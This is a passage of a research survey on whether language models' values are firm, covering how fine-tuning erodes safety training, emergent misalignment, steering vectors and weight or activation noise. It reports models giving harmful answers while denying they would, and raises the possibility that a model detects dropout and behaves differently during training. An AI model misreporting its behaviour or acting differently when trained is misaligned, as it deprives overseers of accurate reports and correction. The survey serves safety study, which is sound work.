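*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models that had seen more examples of a behaviour lost it faster, which suggests that depth does not come simply from more training. The paper compares a model to a set of connected springs, one for each body of text it has learned from. A larger body of text has a stiffer spring, and a disturbance stretches each spring in inverse proportion to its stiffness. If the pre-training text is a thousand times larger than the set of examples used for safety training, a disturbance should move the model a thousand times further from the safety examples than from the pre-training text. This derivation depends on assumptions about how the text is distributed, but it explains why a little fine-tuning can undo a great deal of safety training.

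Ji and colleagues call the whole tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pre-trained model tends to keep its original behaviour. To test it, they saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones and vice versa. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Some of the differences were tiny, and a lower loss could also mean that the earlier snapshots wrote more predictable text, which would be easier for any model to learn.

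Rebound is the more surprising result. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but their safety fell faster and they ended up less safe than the others. The same thing happened with positive and negative film reviews. A higher starting point could explain the faster fall, but not the lower finish. Rebound was also stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training. If extra safe examples also make a model's answers more repeatable, the models that look most stable before harmful training could lose the most safety during it.

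Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a reason. Let $a$ be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, meaning one that meets the developer's standard. Let $\tilde\pi_i^+$ be the share of that probability that falls on a particular aligned answer $i$, and let $\tilde\pi_j^-$ be the corresponding share for a non-aligned answer $j$. In the simplest version of their theory, where training on one answer has no side effects on similar ones, the rebound force is

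$$F_{\text{rebound}}=-a\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^+)^2+(1-a)\sum_j(\tilde\pi_j^-)^2$$

A negative force pushes the model away from aligned answers. For a model that is nearly always aligned, the force is close to minus the first sum, which is the chance that two aligned answers drawn at random match. That sum is 1 if the model always gives the same aligned answer and 0.1 if it spreads its choices evenly over ten aligned answers. High sampling stability therefore goes with a stronger rebound. Huang and colleagues also found a stronger rebound when the training examples were less varied, as the theory predicts.

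A faster fall doesn't have to mean an earlier reversal, however. Suppose a model has only one aligned and one non-aligned answer and trains on the non-aligned one. Each step then reduces the margin by an amount proportional to $a$, so the number of steps needed to reverse a margin of $m$ is proportional to

$$m+1-e^{-m}$$

A margin of 4 takes about 1.7 times as many steps to reverse as a margin of 2, even though it shrinks faster at first, so larger margins protect a choice in this simple case. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, however, the better-trained models ended up less safe, so training must have affected similar answers together or changed something else about the model.

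Huang and colleagues restored aligned behaviour after fine-tuning had weakened it, and found that the models relearned it faster than they had first learned it. When fine-tuning flips a choice, traces of the original choice may therefore remain that comparing answers before and after fine-tuning can't detect.

The content of the training examples matters as well as their number. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 3,000 harmless examples, each chosen in a different way. Before fine-tuning, 2.1% of attempts to obtain a harmful answer succeeded. The rate rose to 5.8% after training on examples that called for medium-sized changes to the weights, and to 18.4% after training on those that called for the largest. Training on this last set also left the model closer to its pre-trained behaviour,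 which is consistent with elasticity. Many examples in the set were short-answer questions that the model would normally have answered at length, so a mismatch of format can apparently erode safety. Bach and colleagues measured refusals, not values in general, but their result shows that the number of examples alone doesn't determine how much pressure fine-tuning applies.

### Harmful fine-tuning and more variable answers

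Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change a model's behaviour far outside that subject. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the examples fit a malicious character better than a helpful one, so training makes the model more likely to act as the malicious character on any subject.

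The insecure-code experiment by Costa and Vicente tested whether answers become less repeatable as a model's values deteriorate. Moral robustness fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, so the spread between a persona's repeated ratings roughly quadrupled. Robustness also fell by 60% after training on secure code, which weakens the case for treating instability as a warning sign. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever answers became more variable would have done so in both cases.

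The size of the disagreements separates the two kinds of training better. Costa and Vicente looked at questions on which a persona's ten ratings varied. The highest and lowest ratings were two or more points apart on 29–33% of these questions after secure-code training, depending on the model, and on 49–74% after insecure-code training. GPT-4o's ratings spanned at least four of the scale's five points on 109 of 3,000 combinations of persona and question after the insecure code, compared with 2 after the secure code and none before either training. It still answered a simple lookup task correctly in all 300 attempts, so it had not lost the ability to follow instructions.

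The pattern held on a personality questionnaire, where GPT-4o's robustness fell by 77% after training on insecure code and 57% after training on secure code. In two Qwen models, three other harmful datasets reduced robustness by 38–47%, compared with 26% for good medical advice. However, after secure-code training, a judge model's rating of the coherence of Qwen3's open-ended answers fell from 99 to 46 out of 100, lower than after insecure-code training, so some of that model's instability may reflect general damage.

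Given these results, it is reasonable to be concerned when a model's repeated answers differ widely, but the results don't show that instability gives early warning. Costa and Vicente measured the models before and after training, whereas an early warning would have to appear before the usual answers changed. Testing for one would require repeating the questions at many points during training.

### Models that act harmfully and describe themselves as aligned

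A model can also keep giving a stable answer after harmful training changes the rest of its behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each copy 150 times whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. They also had a judge model rate each copy's answers to 350 questions on subjects such as discrimination and dangerous advice.

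| Training data | Picked the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

The copies in the last three rows gave the same self-description every time, so a flip rate based on that question would have been zero. They also tended to deny that they would give the harmful answers they had written. When asked which of two answers it was more likely to give, the insecure-code copy picked its own in 97% of cases where that answer was harmless but only 14% where it was harmful. On a broader set of questions, however, these copies rated themselves somewhat more misaligned than the original model rated itself.

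The harmful answers were less consistent than they appear in the table, because a question counts if even one of its ten runs produces a harmful answer. A model with a 20% chance of a harmful answer in each run would give at least one over ten runs on 89% of questions. Weckauff and colleagues found lower rates in single runs. Asking a model questions about itself, or running each question only once, could therefore miss much of what training had changed.

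### Measuring drift against known doses

Researchers can't say that a model resisted training unless they know how small a change their test can detect. To find the noise floor of such a test, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, had 40 combinations of model and settings answer every question twice. On questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would accept more resources than its task needs, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

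A stability measure also needs to be checked against known amounts of harmful training data. Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The questions and the amount of training were the same for every version, so comparing each one with the version trained only on correct advice isolates the effect of the harmful content. The smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times the standard error. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before answering, this was about 3 points on self-interest with reasoning and 6.5 to 8 points without it. Halving the smallest detectable drift would take four times as many test questions.

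In a preliminary run, Kaplan combined seven dimensions of behaviour into one score. After fully harmful training, the score fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, although self-interested answers became much more common and the aligned rate on that dimension fell by about 18 points. If only one of seven equally weighted dimensions falls by 18 points, the overall score falls by 18/7, or about 2.6. With new questions and a larger sample, the aligned rate on self-interest fell by 12 points. Even after training on correct medical advice, Qwen without reasoning refused 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests, while its answers about self-interest became no worse. A model can therefore keep some dispositions through training and lose others, and a single score would not show this.

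Reasoning affected the result even more. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points, for the same fine-tuned versions of Qwen.

| Harmful share of the training answers | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model appears to resist training until nine-tenths of the training answers are harmful, whereas it drifts steadily with reasoning off. Readings of the model's activations also moved steadily towards power-seeking, reaching 71% of their full shift when 75% of the training answers were harmful. The training had therefore changed the model even when its own answers looked the same.

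Reasoning raises the share of aligned answers close to 100%, which leaves less room for drift to show, but this can't account for most of the effect. Without reasoning, the 75% dose lowered the aligned share from 87.8% to 57.4%, a shift of about 1.7 in log-odds. The same shift would have lowered the 96.6% share with reasoning by about 12 points, ten times the observed drop. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets the model's earlier safety training affect its answers again. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the drift at the 75% dose. Meaningless filler of the same length seemed to remove some of it too, though that result is less certain.

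Kaplan tested only small models, and the harmful training was deliberate. But the result makes it harder to link stability with resistance to training, because the same weights count as resistant or not depending on whether the model reasons before answering. A study that measured stability in one mode and drift in the other could find a link, or miss one, for reasons unrelated to how firmly the model holds its values.

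### Training a character to hold

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried to build depth on purpose. They gave three small models eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one devoted to human flourishing. For each character, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements and used DPO to train the small model to answer like a larger model that was following them. The trained model then wrote reflections on its character and held conversations with itself, and they trained it on that text.

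They tested depth by trying to make the models abandon their characters. In one test, they told the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self, and a classifier tried to identify the character from the reply. Characters that came only from a prompt often gave way to the usual helpful assistant. Steering vectors worked well in two of the models but poorly in Qwen2.5-7B, and full character training did best on average. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a character's replies it finds with how often it is right when it names that character.

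| Model | DPO only | DPO and self-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The self-written text clearly helped, but it included 2,000 ten-turn conversations for each character, so part of the improvement may come from practice at staying in character over several turns. The classifier may also recognise a manner of speaking more than values. A model could remain sarcastic while its answer to a moral question changes, and only three of the eleven characters were mainly about values.

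Maiya and colleagues tested whether their models resist prompts, but not whether they resist further training. Their models would suit a test of this well, because the two versions of each character differ in how well they withstand the same prompts. A researcher could fine-tune both versions on the same neutral text and see which loses its character first. If resistance to prompts reflects how deeply a character is ingrained, the version trained on self-written text should keep its character longer. But Ji and colleagues' results suggest that its additional training could make it rebound faster.

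## Whether random disturbance inside the model reveals firmness

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights in a direction that depends on the training examples. A researcher can also move the weights in a random direction, or leave them alone and add random noise to the activations while the model processes a prompt. Researchers hope that these disturbances test values more directly than prompts do, because noise can't give the model a reason to change its answer, as a reworded dilemma or an assigned persona can. A choice that stays the same under a lot of noise might therefore be firm.

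However, enough noise ruins any model. A choice can change because the model no longer understands the question, which shows nothing about its values.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested refusals this way in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They moved the weights of four open models, with seven or eight billion weights each, along a random direction and counted how many of 80 harmful requests each model answered at every step. A step of 0.1 moved each layer's weights by a tenth of their overall size. The models refused about as often as before when the weights were close to their original values, but beyond a certain distance the refusals disappeared almost at once. Peng and colleagues call the region where the refusal rate barely changed a safety basin.

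They summarise it in a score called VISAGE. If $S(\alpha)$ is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers after a step of size $\alpha$, then

$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[\,100-S(\alpha)\;\big|\;S(\alpha)<100\,\big]$$

This is the average percentage of requests that the model still refuses, over steps of up to half the size of the weights in either direction. The condition leaves out steps after which the model refuses nothing, so, taken literally, it removes the width of the basin from the score. A model that refuses everything up to a step of 0.1 and nothing beyond it scores 100, and so does one that refuses everything up to 0.4. A measure of firmness should detect that the second model withstands four times as much disturbance. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in later research.

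They also tested whether the score predicts how well refusals survive harmful fine-tuning. Llama 2 scored 85 and Vicuna, another open model, scored 73. After the smallest of three amounts of harmful training, Llama 2 answered 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna answered 89.2%. After the largest, the figures were 95.4% and 96.7%. The model with the higher score remained slightly safer, but with only two models, a meaningless score would rank them correctly half the time. Both models also lost nearly all their refusals, so a high score did not mean that refusing was hard to train away.

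VISAGE measures refusal of harmful requests, which is much narrower than values. A model could keep refusing such requests while its choices in dilemmas changed, or the reverse. The score also depends on the prompt, not just the weights. One version of Mistral 7B scored 74 with its default system message and 21 with none.

### What a flat region can hide

The margin calculation partly predicts a basin. Because Peng and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, noise could remove most of a refusal's margin without changing the number of refusals.

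Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well as for refusals. When they replaced right-or-wrong scores with the probabilities of the answers, the flat floor and steep walls became a smooth curve, which is evidence that thresholds help produce the basin shape. They argue that thresholds are not the whole explanation, because inside the basin the models often wrote quite different sentences and still reached the same final answer. Whatever the explanation, a researcher who wants to know how close a choice is to changing should record its margin at every step as well as whether it flipped.

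The edge of the basin is also hard to interpret. In the Llama and Qwen models that Chen and colleagues tested, the basin for refusals was about as wide as the one for basic abilities, so when those models stopped refusing, they were also losing the ability to do much else. Only the Mistral model clearly stopped refusing before it lost its basic abilities. Peng and colleagues report that their models still wrote fluently after they stopped refusing, but fluent text doesn't guarantee that a model can still weigh a request.

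Work by Peng and colleagues suggests that random noise can nonetheless expose behaviours that depend on one exact combination of prompt and weights. They tested adversarial prompts that other researchers had designed to get past the refusals of particular models. Small random changes to the weights made these prompts much less effective, but ordinary refusals survived. The Llama 2 sample had only six prompts.

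### Why random directions miss the ones that matter

Peng and colleagues tried eight random directions and found that the average over three was already close to the average over all eight. Such agreement might suggest that the model is equally safe in every direction, but geometry offers another explanation. In a space with $n$ dimensions, the typical overlap between a random direction and any given one, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, is about

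$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

In a model with seven billion weights, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically around $1/\sqrt{7\times10^9}$, or about 0.00001. If only a few directions strongly affect a choice, every random direction will almost completely miss them, and the results will agree for that reason.

The same number shows how much weaker a random disturbance is than a targeted one. A small push changes a margin roughly in proportion to its overlap with the direction that moves the margin most. A random push would have to be about 84,000 times larger than one straight along that direction to have the same effect, and noise that large would probably wreck the model.

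Chen and colleagues searched for the direction that damages a model fastest, then moved the weights along it by the same distances as in the random tests. Even the smallest step they tried destroyed all the abilities they measured. Yet a statistical test on the same kind of model had shown, with 99% confidence, that at least 90% of directions leave refusals completely unchanged at a given noise level. These results are compatible because the dangerous directions are a tiny share of the total.

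Fine-tuning falls between these extremes, and its effect depends on the data. When Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B toward its developer's own further-trained version, safety held up about as well as under random noise. Safety broke down sooner when they moved the model toward a version trained on Alpaca, the machine-written instructions that also shifted opinions on immigration. When they moved it toward a version with harmful training, refusals collapsed quickly while its other abilities remained intact, which did not happen under random noise.

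### A guarantee that covers very little

Chen and colleagues also prove that noise tolerance limits the damage any fine-tuning can do. Suppose a model has a score of $p$, between 0 and 1, when random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is present in every weight. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$, the score with noise will be at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

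where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The result holds for harmful training as well as harmless training, which makes it sound like the missing link between the two kinds of stability.

For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use $\sigma=0.003$ and $p=0.9$, so the guaranteed score falls to one half once fine-tuning has moved the weights by $1.28\times0.003$, or about 0.004. If training changed each of the seven billion weights by just one millionth, the total distance would be about 0.08, roughly twenty times as far. The random noise, by comparison, moves the weights a total distance of about 250. A model can therefore tolerate a large random displacement and still have almost no guaranteed protection against a directed one. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose.

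Their experiment is better evidence for a link than a correlation would be, because they changed one kind of stability and measured the other. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 127 million weights while adding random noise to those weights. The resulting model tolerated more noise and also lost less of its earlier ability during later fine-tuning. But the experiment covered only abilities and harmless training in a tiny model. Evidence from larger models suggests the opposite for safety training. Chen and colleagues found that basins widen with a model's size and the length of its pre-training, whereas Ji and colleagues found in their elasticity experiments that the same two factors made models lose safety training faster.

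### Wide in one direction and narrow in others

In *AsFT* (2026, first released in 2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the random directions with meaningful ones. They subtracted the weights of an unaligned model from those of its safety-trained version and called the difference the alignment direction. They obtained harmful directions by comparing a model's weights before and after training on harmful examples. Llama 2 stayed safe when they moved its weights far along the alignment direction, but became unsafe after a short move along a harmful one. They therefore describe the safe region as a narrow basin rather than a round one.

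The contrast fits what Chen and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues go further and treat movement at right angles to the alignment direction as the main source of danger, which can't be right in general. Almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found random directions to be safe, so only some perpendicular directions can be dangerous.

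Their measurements of overlap don't settle the question either. On average, harmful directions overlapped with the alignment direction by 0.0006 and random ones by 0.0085, which the researchers take as a sign that harmful training avoids the alignment direction unusually well. But 0.0085 is a doubtful baseline, because random directions in a space of seven billion dimensions should overlap by about 0.00001. The measured figure is hundreds of times larger, which suggests that the calculation compared much smaller sets of numbers or that the directions weren't fully random.

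The practical result is stronger. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with a penalty for perpendicular movement, using five data mixtures with up to 20% harmful examples. An average of 4.1% of answers were unsafe, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on the intended task did not fall. Direction therefore affects how much safety a given amount of training removes, even if the simple rule about right angles is wrong.

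In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) mapped how well Llama 3 predicted harmful text as they moved its weights in directions informed by the model's own gradients. Fine-tuning changed the curvature of this map by only 1.5%, compared with 20% for the equivalent map of ordinary text. They infer that fine-tuning displaces safe behaviour without erasing it. If so, the map may help developers restore safe behaviour, but comparing its shape before and after training is a poor way to detect that the behaviour has changed.

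### How a steering vector is made

Activations offer a more manageable target. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, represents each token at each layer with 3,584 numbers, so a random direction there overlaps with any given one by about 0.017, over a thousand times more than in the space of weights. Researchers can also choose a direction that has something to do with the value they are testing. The usual recipe resembles the one for the Assistant Axis. A researcher takes many pairs of answers, one that expresses a value and one that doesn't, and records the activations $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ at the last token of each. The steering vector is the average difference, and the researcher adds a multiple of it at one layer while the model answers:

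$$\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^+-h_i^-\right),\qquad h\rightarrow h+\lambda\mu$$

The strength $\lambda$ suggests a natural measure of firmness. A researcher could increase it until the model's choice flips and record the value at which that happens. If each unit of strength shifts the margin by $s$, a choice with a margin of $m$ flips at

$$\lambda^*=\frac{m}{s}$$

Unlike reruns, this can distinguish a margin of 5 from a margin of 10. But a high $\lambda^*$ can also mean that the vector is bad.

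| Case | Margin $m$ | Shift per unit $s$ | Strength needed to flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference, good vector | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong preference, good vector | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Weak preference, poor vector | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

The last two rows would look equally firm, and Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, show that confusing them is a serious possibility. They made vectors from 38 sets of questions about personality, truthfulness and safety, and measured how steeply the preference of each of six models rose with $\lambda$. The slope varied widely between concepts, and it correlated at 0.76 with how cleanly the two groups of activations separated in the source data. In an artificial setting where they knew the true direction, vectors from more cleanly separated data pointed closer to it. A value may therefore seem to resist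 steering because the researcher's examples were poor and produced an inaccurate vector.

Even a good vector might work through a shortcut instead of capturing the meaning of a value. *Steering Geometry* (2026) tests for this with a psychological theory in which some values support each other and others conflict. If a vector does capture the meaning, pushing towards that value should also strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. The methods whose vectors best matched the theory produced this pattern more consistently, so a researcher can check a vector for it before trusting the strength at which a choice flips.

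Prompts also differ in how much they respond to steering. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts hardly responded at ordinary strengths. Extreme strengths shifted the model's preferences on nearly all of these, but the text then often became incoherent or off-topic. For such prompts, a researcher learns only that the choice held until the model's output broke down. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) counts broken replies separately so that they aren't mistaken for changed answers.

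Another check is to steer the model by the same amount in a random direction. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a model had to answer from one of two conflicting documents. Steering one of Google's Gemma models along a learned direction changed its choice of document in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 of 960 for a random direction. If the random direction had changed the choice as often, the result would have shown only that the model was fragile.

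### Steering moral choices

Few studies have steered value-laden choices in a way that bears on firmness. The closest is La Cava and Tagarelli's *Echoes of Deeds* (2026). They told eight open models about a person's past conduct, then asked whether that person would act generously, neutrally or selfishly in an unrelated situation, such as being credited €30 by mistake. They computed a steering vector as the average difference between activations after a good deed and after a neutral one. They then added or subtracted this vector, scaled to a tenth of the activations' typical size, in prompts that mentioned only neutral conduct.

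In Gemma 2 2B, adding the vector raised the probability of the moral action by 17.1 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding it multiplied the odds by 12.1 but raised the probability by only 0.8 points. Subtracting it divided the odds by 11.2 and lowered the probability by 2.6 points. Qwen's probabilities changed little because its margins were large, meaning it already strongly favored one action over the other. If a model gives an action a probability of 99.9%, the odds are 999 to 1, and dividing them by 11.2 still leaves a probability of 98.9%.

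Judged by flip rate alone, Qwen would therefore look almost immovable, even though the vector shifted its odds a lot. Its choices held against this amount of steering because the margins were larger than the shift, but a somewhat stronger push might have flipped many of them. A researcher should report both the margin and the shift.

La Cava and Tagarelli also compare the effect of steering with that of prompting. In the models where each extra good deed in the prompt kept raising the odds of a moral choice, their standard amount of steering had the same effect as 1.5 to 8.7 additional deeds, with a median of 2.8. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) suggests that the relationship between the two effects can be regular. Its model of how they combine predicted a language model's answers with a correlation of 0.96 on a financial news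 labelling task, though that task involved no values.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, steered models' judgments of whether an action was acceptable, using a direction computed from the difference between questions that mentioned a social rule and questions that mentioned outcomes. In Qwen2.5-7B, this direction shifted the model's preference by an average of 1.7 in log-odds, while two random directions of equal size shifted it by 0.6 and 0.8. Without this control, researchers would have attributed far too much of the shift to the chosen direction. Shi also shows why raw steering strengths can mislead. A strength of 60 in a compressed copy of Qwen and a strength of 2 in Llama 3.1 were the same disturbance relative to the size of each model's activations.

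In one test, steering flipped three of ten judgments based on rules but none of ten based on outcomes, even though it moved the preference in the outcome judgments by 2.6 on average. Shi suggests that the model was too confident about the outcome judgments for steering to flip them. Large margins would produce this result, but a difference of three flips in ten could easily be chance. Steering also pushed towards "acceptable", so it couldn't have flipped any judgment that was already "acceptable".

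Steering a model towards more consistent moral reasoning has had mixed results. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tracked which ethical theory dominated each step of a model's reasoning. Reasoning that kept switching between theories was 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasion, which is some evidence that different kinds of stability tend to occur together. But when they steered the models' activations, the link between consistent reasoning and accurate answers grew stronger in Qwen2.5-72B and disappeared in Llama 3.3 70B.

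Most other researchers who steer a model's values want to control them. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) adjusts the steering strength for each token so that the text expresses the desired value and stays fluent, and *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses similar vectors to match a model to a particular user. None of these studies measures firmness. To do so, a researcher would have to find the smallest steering strength that changes the model's choice in each dilemma, then check whether the dilemmas that needed the most steering were also the most stable under rewording.

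### Models that recover in mid-answer

A model can sometimes undo the effect of steering while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday and mathematical tasks while pushing their activations towards an unrelated subject. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a mostly sensible explanation.

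Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1% of theirs. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. These recoveries were most common at intermediate steering strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and the model could not recover under strong steering.

Much of this depends on the text the model has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening to its answer, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, more often than a steered model given the same kind of opening. But rereading on-topic text explained only about half of the improvement after a restart, so something else also helped the model stay on topic.

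These experiments steered the model toward irrelevant subjects, not different values, so the result may not carry over to moral choices. An explanation of probability that mentions lying down is plainly off topic, but a steered moral judgment still answers the question, so the model may have nothing obvious to correct. If models do recover when making moral choices, the measured firmness will depend on how much they write, because a one-letter reply gives the model no room to correct itself. The prompt would also matter, since an instruction to get back on track when going off-topic raised the recovery rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 3.8% to 14.8%.

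### Models that notice the noise

Noise can give a model some information, although the case for using it assumed that it gives none. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models two sentences, disturbed the activations for one, and asked which it was. They disturbed the activations by adding random noise or by using dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. With enough disturbance, every model identified the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most did so perfectly.

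A model might choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To rule this out, the researchers asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. Every model had a range of noise strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still answer at least 95% of the easy questions correctly. For Qwen3-32B, the range ran from a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.22. When the models saw one sentence and had to say whether it had been disturbed, they gave false alarms in at most 12.6% of cases. At the top of the range, most of them detected noise at least 95.9% of the time.

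The easy questions would be a useful control in tests of values. If a model can still say which sentence is about animals, a changed moral choice is less likely to come from a failure to understand the dilemma. However, weighing two values may need abilities that these questions don't test.

Because models can notice noise, adding it may do more than disturb their computation. Developers sometimes use dropout in training, and Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a model might therefore learn to recognise when it is being trained. If it behaved differently during training, adding noise could trigger that behaviour and hide what the model would ordinarily choose. But the models reported the noise only because they were asked about it. The experiment doesn't show that they use this information when they answer moral questions, and a model that can detect a disturbance can't necessarily resist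 it.

A researcher could test this by adding the noise to an irrelevant sentence before the dilemma rather than to the dilemma itself, at strengths just below and just above the point where the model can locate it. If the choices start to change only once the model can locate the noise, detection may be affecting them. If they change gradually across that point, the simpler explanation is that the noise has spread through the network and shifted the margins.

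## What can make a model look more or less stable than its values are

A model may look more stable than its values are if it gives the same answer every time because it applies a simple rule or always picks the first option. It may look less stable if its answers change because the case is close, or because the researcher's small change was a good reason to choose differently.

### Stability that comes from a calculation

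Rethink Priorities' study of how models handle risk is the best-documented case of stability that may not come from a settled attitude. The gamble in the study's token game, an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, has an expected value, or average payout, of 10 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues fit a curve to the share of runs in which a model takes a sure payment of $x$ tokens instead:

$$P(\text{sure}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x)}},\qquad CE=-\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_1}$$

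The certainty equivalent, $CE$, is the sure payment at which the curve crosses 50%, where the model treats the payment and the gamble as equal. A risk-averse model has a low $CE$ because it gives up some expected tokens for certainty. If a model gambles when the sure payment is 9 tokens and takes the payment when it is 10, its estimated $CE$ is about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral in this test.

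The researchers then changed the prompt in ways that should not affect a real attitude to risk. They used 37 structural variants, which kept the prompt's content but changed its presentation, for instance by putting the options in a table, giving the odds as 5 in 10, or adopting the tone of a legal contract or a detective story. They also used 31 semantic variants, which added a sentence, such as that it was a Tuesday or that a financial advisor would review the answer. The table gives the spread of the estimates in tokens.

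| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reruns) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Structural variants | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Semantic variants | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers together or separate | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

A larger spread means less stability, so Claude Opus 5 was by far the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as more stable than the others. The zeros are slightly weaker evidence of stability than they appear. For the structural and semantic variants, the researchers left out the most extreme fifth of the estimates, so a few variants may have changed a model's choices without affecting the reported spread. The offers also rose in steps of one token. If a rewording moved a model's point of indifference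 from 9.1 to 9.9 tokens, a model that switched sharply would still choose the gamble over 9 tokens and 10 tokens over the gamble, so the estimate would not change.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, in three sizes. The spreads mostly shrank from one generation to the next and were smaller in larger models. Over the same period, the certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, so the models became risk-neutral as they became stable. The researchers suggest that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and choose the option with the larger number. Since a calculation gives the same result however the question is worded, the stability would come from calculating rather than from a settled attitude to risk.

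Some of their evidence fits this well. The early models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the offers together or explained themselves before answering, and both conditions make the calculation easier. If calculation is the cause, models should also be less stable in realistic scenarios where they depart from the expected value, but this was true of only some scenarios. In three where the bad outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue, changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 15–24% of the range of offers. In three matched scenarios where the same bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank, changes to the prompt moved it by only 1–6%, although the models departed from the expected value just as much.

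Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that models are stable when a single norm settles the case, whether that norm is to maximise a quantity or never to cross a threshold. When it is unclear whether to maximise or to hold back, the model makes a fresh decision each time, and small changes can sway it. Six scenarios is a small sample, and mentioning a disaster may widen the margin between the options, which would produce the same result. But the threshold scenarios show that models can be stable without maximising expected value.

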